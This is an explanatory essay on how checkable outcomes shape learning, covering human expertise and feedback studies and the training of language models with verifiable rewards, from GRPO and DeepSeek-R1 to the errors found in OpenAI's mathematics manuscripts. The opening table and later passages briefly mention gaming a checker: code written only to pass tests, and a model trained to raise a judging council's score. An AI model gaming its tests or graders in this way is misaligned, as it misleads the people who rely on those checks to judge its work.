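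| Speed | Instant | Usually seconds | Months or years | Years | Years or decades |
| Scale | Millions at once | Thousands at once | One result per patient | One result per large trial | A few agendas per laboratory |
| Low noise | No noise | Little, except on untested inputs | Noisy: knees vary, and so do surgeons | Very noisy: people cheat on diets | Very noisy: luck matters a great deal |
| Continuous reward | Possible, by counting broken rules, but a poor guide | Share of tests passed, or speed | Pain and mobility scores | Weight or blood pressure, as proxies | Citations, as a poor proxy |
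| Is the other option seen? | Yes | Yes | Never for the same knee | Only in a comparison group | Almost never |
| Does the judgement change the outcome? | No | No | Sometimes: hopeful patients may report less pain | Sometimes: believers may stick to it longer | Often: a favoured agenda attracts money and talent |
| Is the standard disputed? | No | Sometimes, about what users need | Sometimes, about how much risk is worth taking | A little, about health against enjoyment | Often |
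| Does anyone gain by deceiving the checker? | Only a cheat, whom the rules expose | Yes, by writing code that only passes the tests | Sometimes, if the surgeon is paid per operation | Yes, anyone selling the diet | Yes, anyone seeking funds |

Whether the diet prevents heart attacks is a fairly objective question, but answering it takes thousands of people and many years. Suppose that 5 in 100 people have a heart attack over ten years, and the diet would reduce that to 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 6,700 people on the diet and as many off it. It would take them ten years to check one diet, whereas a program can check a sudoku solution in about a millisecond.

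### Costly truth and disputed standards

More money and patience would settle most questions about the diet. The same was true of thalidomide, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites as a case where people's ability to make something exceeded their ability to verify it. Pregnant women took the drug in the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects. The drug was dangerous from the first prescription, but doctors took years to discover this.

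More evidence doesn't settle every disagreement. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient should have a knee replacement, and then learn exactly how her life would go with and without it. If they now agree, they had been disagreeing about the facts. But one may still favour the operation because she could go hill-walking again, while the other thinks a more comfortable chair would be good enough. More data on knees won't resolve this, but the patient might help by saying how much she cares about hill-walking.

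*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where disagreement of this kind remains, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. For example, if 70 per cent of qualified readers think a poem is good, any fixed verdict will contradict at least 30 per cent of them. The theorem doesn't identify which disagreements will last. In 1950 many doctors disagreed about whether smoking caused lung cancer, so a poll would have made the question look like a matter of taste.

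*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) leaves poems and paintings out of its classification to keep the problem manageable. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he said that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggested using a council of language models to judge writing. Developers could then train a model to raise the council's score. But the score would measure the council's preferences, so readers who disagreed with its judgments would have no reason to accept it as a test of good writing.

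A research agenda has both problems, because its outcomes take years and scientists disagree about which ones matter. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Someone who didn't do the analysis has to reconstruct the reasoning before judging it, and if she skips steps, she may miss errors that build on one another. This seems right for most research but less so for formal proofs, because a program can check a very long proof without anybody understanding it.

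### Is checking easier in general?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argued that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one. He thought the opposite intuition came from P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Even if they are right, this only means that checking is easier than solving for some of the problems that are easy to check.

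Wentworth's counterexample to the idea that answers are always easier to check than to produce was the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, for instance one that prints "hello" and does nothing else. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reader objected that "generate" was being used in two senses. Solving a sudoku means finding the answer to a particular puzzle, whereas Wentworth's programmer could make up any program she liked. Another reader pointed out that multiplying two large primes is easy, but verifying from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is hard. The check becomes easy if the person who multiplied the primes hands them over. Several replies said that a checker can similarly ask for a proof about a program and refuse any program whose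 proof is too hard to follow.

A checker can also handle borderline cases by refusing them. One reader imagined asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person checking can ask for a taller pile instead.

A reply defending the post argued that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for something that fools both the test and the person using it. Software security is an example. Wei wrote that a layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram is working. She can see whether her photos upload, but not whether a stranger can read her messages. A programmer can avoid risky methods when writing the site, while a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack.

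People can confirm a reported flaw much more easily than they can find one themselves. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike therefore suggested using one language model to find possible bugs in another's code. But as a reader of Wentworth's post noted, fixing each reported problem doesn't show that none remain.

Wentworth is right that checking isn't always easier, but his example matters much less when the checker is free to reject every option. Someone buying software can reject every version she doesn't understand. But a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a few treatments to choose from, with no proof that any of them will work, and refusing them all leaves the tumour untreated.

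### Predicting what AI will automate

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) argued that the best predictor of whether a neural network will take over a task is whether people can verify the result. Karpathy contrasted this with computers in the 1980s, when the best predictor was whether people could specify the task exactly, as they could with bookkeeping. A neural network needs to be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy used this to explain why AI had advanced quickly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work. He allowed that a model might learn other skills by imitation or by generalizing from what it had practised.

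Keles (2025) had made a similar forecast that March in *Verifiability is the Limit*. He tentatively predicted that language models could succeed in every field with a perfect oracle, meaning a way to tell without error whether an attempt worked. By November he had concluded that a perfect check wasn't enough. His example was factoring, where multiplication exposes a wrong answer but doesn't show how wrong it is. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts can show which was better. He therefore changed his slogan to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

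Keles's revision gives more weight to Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, than Wei did. Averaging right and wrong answers works only if the model sometimes gets one right. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once in eight tries. A model that guesses the factors of a 2,000-digit number will, in practice, never get any reward.

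Factoring doesn't refute Wei's law, because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But this condition makes the law hard to test, since its defenders can call any problem that AI fails to solve impossible. A fairer test would use tasks that people can already do and that a model sometimes gets right. If the model hardly improved after long training on such a task with a fast, accurate checker, that would count against the law.

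Wei's own evidence is weak. He observed that AI had solved most of the tests researchers had proposed for it, and that most of them were easy to verify. But he also said that tests without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves hardly any hard-to-check tests for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether being easy to check helped AI solve the others.

Karpathy later added a second cause, which he called "labs care". He believed that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, he also attributed progress in coding partly to its value to businesses, which leads companies to assign more people to it. That is probably true, but it weakens the evidence for his original claim, because code would be ahead of poetry even if checkability made no difference. He also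 mentioned that leading models may tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. This answer is very easy to check, so the mistake suggests that checkability does little for a task that nobody has trained the model to do.

To separate the two causes, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same programming problems, with the same amount of computing. A thorough test suite would determine one copy's rewards, and people who read the code but can't run it would determine the other's. If both copies improved equally on hidden tests of new problems, Wei and Karpathy would have overstated the value of an accurate checker. Rapid progress on tasks with no good checker would also be evidence against their view, unless better imitation or skills from checkable tasks explained it.

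## How well do people learn with good feedback and without it?

Psychologists can study the effects of good and bad feedback by comparing jobs. A firefighter who misjudges whether a staircase will hold finds out at once, but a manager who turns down a good applicant usually never learns of the mistake. If external feedback is as important as argued so far, experience should make the firefighter more skilled, while the manager may only become more confident.

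### Two conditions for trusting an expert

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

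Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They usually thought of only one plan, pictured how it would go, and used it if they saw nothing wrong. This worked because buildings about to collapse tend to show signs of it, and the commanders had more than ten years' experience of fires. Nurses in a unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular babies found a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

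Share prices don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A trader can therefore get fast feedback for thirty years without learning to predict prices, because there is hardly any pattern to learn.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he could tell how well each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed him that the assessments had almost no value. This feedback was accurate, but it was about candidates in general, and he went on feeling just as sure about each new one.

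Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, compared the setting where people acquire information with the setting where they use it. They call a learning environment kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. Suppose a radiologist trains on scans, half of which show a tumour. She correctly flags 90 per cent of the tumours and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy scans, so when she flags a scan she is right nine times in ten. She then moves to a screening clinic where one scan in 200 shows a tumour. If she still flags tumours and healthy scans at the same rates, only about 4 per cent of the scans she flags will show a tumour. All the feedback in her training was correct, but she learned from it to trust her flags far more than she should in the clinic.

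Feedback can also be fast, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. The patients soon fell ill, which made his record look superb, and more practice could only have made it look better. To discover his mistake, he needed to compare them with similar patients whose tongues he hadn't touched.

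### Rain, pneumonia and politics

Hogarth used a meteorologist as his example of someone well placed to develop good intuitions, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared well over ten thousand forecasts by US National Weather Service staff with the weather that followed. The forecasters were very well calibrated over most of the probability scale.

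Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Nine physicians examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated the probability that each had pneumonia. Chest X-rays then showed who had it. The doctors' highest estimates averaged about 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of the patients given those estimates had pneumonia.

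Feedback can't easily explain the whole difference between the forecasters and the doctors. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, but they also had computer predictions to start from, and stating probabilities was part of their job. Pneumonia is much rarer among people with coughs than rain is in Chicago, and a doctor who fears missing a case may give a high number to be safe. Doctors also get some feedback. They usually X-ray the patients they are most worried about, so they should have seen plenty of clear X-rays, though they may never have counted them.

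Comparing different tasks in the same profession removes some of these differences. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed occupations in which experienced people performed well, such as livestock judging and astronomy, and others in which they performed badly, such as stockbroking and selecting staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at noticing fraud. Talent and schooling can't explain a gap between two tasks done by the same person. Predictability still might, because hail is harder to forecast than rain. Hail is also less common, so forecasters get fewer chances to learn about it.

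Other researchers have compared professionals with simple statistical rules. A rule might predict a student's grades by giving fixed weights to a few test scores and adding them up. William Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), collected 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. A lack of information doesn't explain the professionals' results. In an earlier review by Grove and Paul Meehl, described in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the rules never had more information than the people, and often had less.

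The rules also had another advantage, because statisticians generally choose the weights from records of how earlier cases turned out, whereas a psychologist may never hear what became of most patients. So a rule may do better because it was built with better feedback, or simply because it treats the same case the same way every time.

An experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970), which Kahneman and Klein also describe, helps to separate these explanations. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, weighted to best predict that clinician's own judgements, right or wrong. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

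A model of this kind learned nothing from the correct diagnoses. It was more accurate than the clinician because it applied the clinician's usual approach consistently, while the clinician might judge the same profile differently from one day to the next. This consistency improves accuracy without external feedback, but the model still repeats the clinician's systematic errors, such as always giving too much weight to one scale. Goldberg still needed the independent diagnoses to find out that the models were better.

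In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested people working where feedback is poor. Over about two decades, he asked 284 experts on politics and economics for more than 80,000 probability estimates. Typically, they estimated how likely something, such as a country's defence spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were no better at long-range forecasts than well-informed people from outside the field. Kahneman and Klein concluded that forecasting large historical events "is simply impossible" because the events are too complex.

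Unpredictability alone doesn't seem to explain Tetlock's results. Simple formulas that extended recent trends beat the experts, and experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. Neither could have happened if the events had been entirely unpredictable. The experts also had very poor feedback, because many forecasts took years to come due and experts whose forecasts failed could say they had only got the timing wrong. Tetlock's study can't show how much they would have improved with quick scores on shorter-term questions, which later forecasting tournaments provided.

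### How confidence survives without skill

In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people so readily trust judgements that research shows to be poor. They answered that acting on a judgement often produces good results regardless of the person's skill, and also hides the results that would prove the judgement wrong.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would do the job well. A manager interviews everyone and forms strong impressions, but her choices are no better than random. On average, 14 of her 20 hires will do well, so she will probably think she is a decent judge of people. Of the 80 applicants she rejected, 56 would also have done well, the same 70 per cent, but she doesn't see how they perform in jobs elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Usefulness of Selection Devices* points out that an employer knows how many people it rejected but can't tell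 which rejections were mistakes.

If only 10 of the 100 applicants would do well, the same manager would end up with two good hires and 18 bad ones, and would soon lose faith in her interviews. She has no skill in either case. Only the base rate, the proportion of applicants who would succeed, is different.

A manager with some skill might give ratings that have a correlation of 0.3 with how well people later perform, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve and 70 per cent of applicants would do well, about 84 per cent of his top 20 will succeed, which is roughly 17 good hires, compared with an average of 14 from drawing names from a hat. But someone drawing names from a hat will get 17 or more about 8 per cent of the time, so one round of hiring is weak evidence of skill. A good training course could also raise the first manager's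 success rate from 70 to 84 per cent. Her results would then look just like his, and she could easily credit her interviews.

In their later review *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), Einhorn and Hogarth reported that they had combined factors like these in a formal model and found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement. The review also describes a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. They do tip well, perhaps because of the service. He could find out by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. But if his hunches are right, the experiment will cost him money.

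*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes how, in 1979, a new Texas law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students after it had already chosen its class. The school had first rejected these applicants, largely because of interviews in which interviewers could ask whatever they liked. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, they had done about as well as the other students in their studies, clinical work and honours, and were no more likely to have dropped out. Fifty students are too few to rule out a small difference, and good teaching may have narrowed any gap. But the school would normally never have learned how the applicants it rejected turned out, and its interviewers would have had no reason to doubt their judgement.

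Dana and colleagues also tested whether interviewers notice when an interview gives them no useful information. They asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a semester. In one group, the interviewee secretly stopped answering honestly halfway through. From then on, the interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of the interviewers noticed. They rated the interview's usefulness at 3.31 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.00 when the interviewee answered similar questions truthfully and 3.12 in ordinary conversations. These differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that nonsense answers made interviewers less confident.

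The interviews may also have made the predictions worse. Students' predictions correlated at 0.31 with actual grades when they had held an interview and at 0.61 when they had only background information. Earlier grades alone, which the students knew, would have given 0.65. This result is less certain because there were only seven sets of semester grades to predict, and in a second experiment, where people watched interviews, access to them made almost no difference to accuracy. The finding about confidence is stronger and more troubling for employers. According to studies that Dana and colleagues cite, human resources executives trust unstructured interviews more than other methods even when they know the evidence against them.

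Additional facts about a case, like an interview, can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, some of them clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient, each with five possible answers. None of the later parts told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Their accuracy rose only from about 26 to 28 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

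### When feedback doesn't help

More feedback does not always help. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), a meta-analysis, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. People who received information about their performance did better on average by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback went with worse performance.

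Some of those negative results must have been chance. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, and if all had been that size with the same true benefit, roughly one in ten would still have come out negative. More than a third did, which is too many for chance alone to explain, so some kinds of feedback probably do harm. Kluger and DeNisi thought that feedback works less well when it turns people's attention from the task to themselves. A piano teacher who says "your left hand is late in bar twelve" gives the pupil something to fix. If the teacher says "you're the worst in the class", that may be true, but the pupil might spend the next lesson thinking about it instead of bar twelve.

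Kluger and DeNisi measured how feedback from other people affected performance, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether learners can do without outside information. A music pupil might play worse after criticism and still need someone to point out the wrong notes. Their result does show that correct feedback helps only if the learner can use it.

Feedback can improve the skill it targets without improving others. Before training, most people are overconfident about hard questions. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that when Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, 53 per cent of the answers were right. In several such experiments, people were 65 to 70 per cent confident when they were right about half the time.

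In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 questions, each followed by detailed feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. So the volunteers needed very little information to improve. Someone who learns that she is right 60 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure can lower her numbers. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. Lowering her numbers would make her calibration worse on questions so easy that she was already underconfident.

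Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the failure to carry over as a sign that people had a problem beyond turning a feeling of confidence into a number. They suspected that people pick an answer and then mostly think of reasons for it, so they asked participants to write down reasons before stating their confidence. Listing reasons against the chosen answer improved calibration, while listing reasons for it did not. Nobody told the participants which answers were right. They already knew things that counted against their answers but hadn't thought of them, just as the woman looking for her passport already knew she had emptied her desk.

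### Getting better without being told

People can also learn to see finer differences without anyone marking their answers. In a vernier task, two short vertical lines appear one above the other, and the viewer says whether the lower one is slightly to the left or right. Manfred Fahle and Shimon Edelman found in *Long-term Learning in Vernier Acuity* (1993) that people improved with practice even without feedback. In *The Role of Feedback in Learning a Vernier Discrimination Task* (1997), Michael Herzog and Fahle showed that false feedback can be worse than none, since learning stopped when people received verdicts unrelated to their answers. A percentage score at the end of each block of trials worked about as well as a verdict on every answer.

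Without feedback, the viewer still gets plenty of information from outside, because each trial shows a new pair of lines, but isn't told whether the answer was right. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010), in *Augmented Hebbian Reweighting*, tested when people can learn without being told. They trained four groups to judge the tilt of a faint pattern. Two groups had an easier version of the task, which they got right about 85 per cent of the time, and two had a harder version, which they got right about 65 per cent of the time. One group at each level received feedback. All the groups improved except the one that had the harder task and no feedback.

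Liu and colleagues explained this by supposing that people treat their own answers as correct. At 85 per cent accuracy, most of these answers are right, and they strengthen the visual signals that go with a left or right tilt. At 65 per cent, about one answer in three is wrong, and the mistakes aren't spread evenly. If someone tends to say "left" whenever the pattern is faint, learning from her own answers will strengthen that habit. When the same researchers mixed easy trials with hard ones in a follow-up experiment, people learned without feedback, apparently because the easy trials taught them what to look for in the hard ones.

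So a learner who is already mostly right may need only more examples. One with a consistent bias needs outside feedback, though an occasional overall score may be enough to reveal the bias. The hiring manager could get accurate feedback on every hire and still not learn how the people she rejected would have done, so she would have to hire a few of them. Kahneman had accurate statistics on his officer candidates but needed a way to make himself act on them.

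In the vernier task, the experimenters had also told people what "left" and "right" meant, which isn't something people can learn from practice. Someone who picks mushrooms every autumn can learn to tell apart two species that grow side by side, because the differences are visible, but looking won't show her which one is poisonous. If a reliable neighbour tells her that it is the one with white gills, she can use what she has learned about telling them apart.

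## What does training on checkable answers give a language model?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades every answer a language model gives during training. Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming this way. Researchers still disagree about whether a model learns anything new from the grades or just becomes more reliable at things it could already do.

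### One round of training

Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the answer key lists 24. The model writes eight rollouts, each with its own working, and a program compares the final answers with the key. The two rollouts that end in 24 get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

The training procedure then compares each rollout with the rest of its group. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, this comparison produces a number called the advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the formula for rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as

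$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

where each $r$ is a reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Here the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only one rollout in eight had been correct, it would have got about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

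The update then adjusts the probability of every token in a rollout according to that rollout's advantage. A correct rollout may contain a miscount that the model later corrected, and the miscount gets as much credit as the correction. This matters less over thousands of questions, because useful steps turn up more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, while irrelevant steps turn up about equally in both.

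If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Rahman, Shen and colleagues therefore trained each model only on questions it had got right between 1 and 15 times in 16 tries (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). On one set of algorithmic puzzles, their smaller models never succeeded in 16 tries, so the researchers had to use larger models.

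### DeepSeek-R1 and two systems that search

The best-known demonstration of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. They first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to GRPO without worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, its accuracy started at 15.6 per cent. After training, it was 71.0 per cent according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, and 77.9 per cent according to the Nature paper.

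R1-Zero's written reasoning also grew much longer. The model began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through, which made its reasoning hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples at the start and rewards based on human preferences later. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the exam.

Liu and colleagues compare both models with DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2 per cent. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because V3 had its own post-training. R1-Zero's improvement from its own starting point is better evidence, though part of it may have come from learning to finish answers and put them in the place the checker reads.

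A checker can also be useful without any training. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that worked on packing eleven hexagons, doesn't train its language models. A model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the system shows the best programs to the model when it asks for the next change. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that this reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931. It also produced a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 takes 49. But the language model is no better at packing hexagons after the search, because all the progress is in the programs the system keeps.

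AlphaProof learned from millions of proofs that a checker had accepted. It can also spend days on a single hard problem, generating easier and harder variants and training on those before it returns to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into the checker's language. It took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

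Systems of this kind have since moved on to research mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) collects 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals, and by 2 October 2026 the system Axiom Prover had written machine-checked proofs of 40 of them. Mathematicians had already proved these theorems, so the system's task was to find proofs that would pass a computer's check.

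### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Four days later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on problems that it presented as open, all by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model, so the manuscripts are evidence of what a leading model can do but don't show how much of its ability came from checkable rewards.

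*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, in which a small, trusted program checks every step. The other results relied on ordinary mathematical prose, which someone has to read and check.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ about who noticed the problem: Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos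 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, but only in arguments that someone has written in Lean.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). His main worry is that more than half have no Lean proof, and he thinks some of those will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how selective the collection is. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, thought seven were relevant and found only one formally verified.

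Errors in a written proof don't necessarily make its theorem false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions held after the arguments were revised.

A Lean proof has a different weakness. It establishes exactly the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. One way to state this is that for every number $n$ there is a twin prime larger than $n$. If the author leaves out "larger than $n$", Lean will accept a one-line proof that gives 3 as the twin prime for every $n$, which leaves the conjecture open.

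Several independent checks have found similar but much less blatant mismatches. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI manuscript about two-dimensional simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Dropping a condition like this strengthens a theorem that says all such shapes have some property, but weakens one that says such a shape exists, because a shape of any dimension will then do.

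In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but readers of the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

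The fullest outside check so far is of a later result, OpenAI's claim in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics. A committee of five physicists examined the claim. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

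Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. The physicists could still accept the result because Lean had checked about a million lines of code, and they only had to determine whether the final theorem was the right one. This is an extreme case of checking being easier than solving, though the checking still took five specialists two weeks.

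People who write formal statements by hand make similar mistakes. The team behind the Annals dataset reviewed its 50 statements and then had AI systems audit them, which found errors in 11. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole research papers, reports 21 places where the formal statements differed from the originals even though every proof was complete. Results with both a Lean proof and a statement that experts have compared with the original problem are therefore about as secure as anything in mathematics. Those with only a Lean proof are very likely true as stated, and the rest of the October manuscripts are claims by a capable but fallible author.

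### New ability, or old ability used more reliably?

RLVR could improve a model without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. The trained models beat their base models when given a single attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

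Suppose a test has 100 problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on each of 60 of those 80 problems but can no longer solve the other 20 of the 80. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 8 on average and the trained model 54. With about 13 attempts, they solve the same number on average. With 64, the base model solves nearly all of its 80, while the trained model solves no more than 60.

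Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as practised at the time, makes a model favour solutions it could already find and lose some of the others. By contrast, models that had imitated a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems they could not solve before.

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Someone who guessed a random whole number from 0 to 999 a thousand times for an AIME question would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting the answer at least once. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if the working was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME papers even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the working, so the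 result depends on that judge's accuracy. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' working themselves and found valid solutions to hard problems among the guesses.

Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), a study by researchers at Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On mathematics problems that the starting model could already do fairly well, the trained model sometimes did little or no better when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found much the same, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

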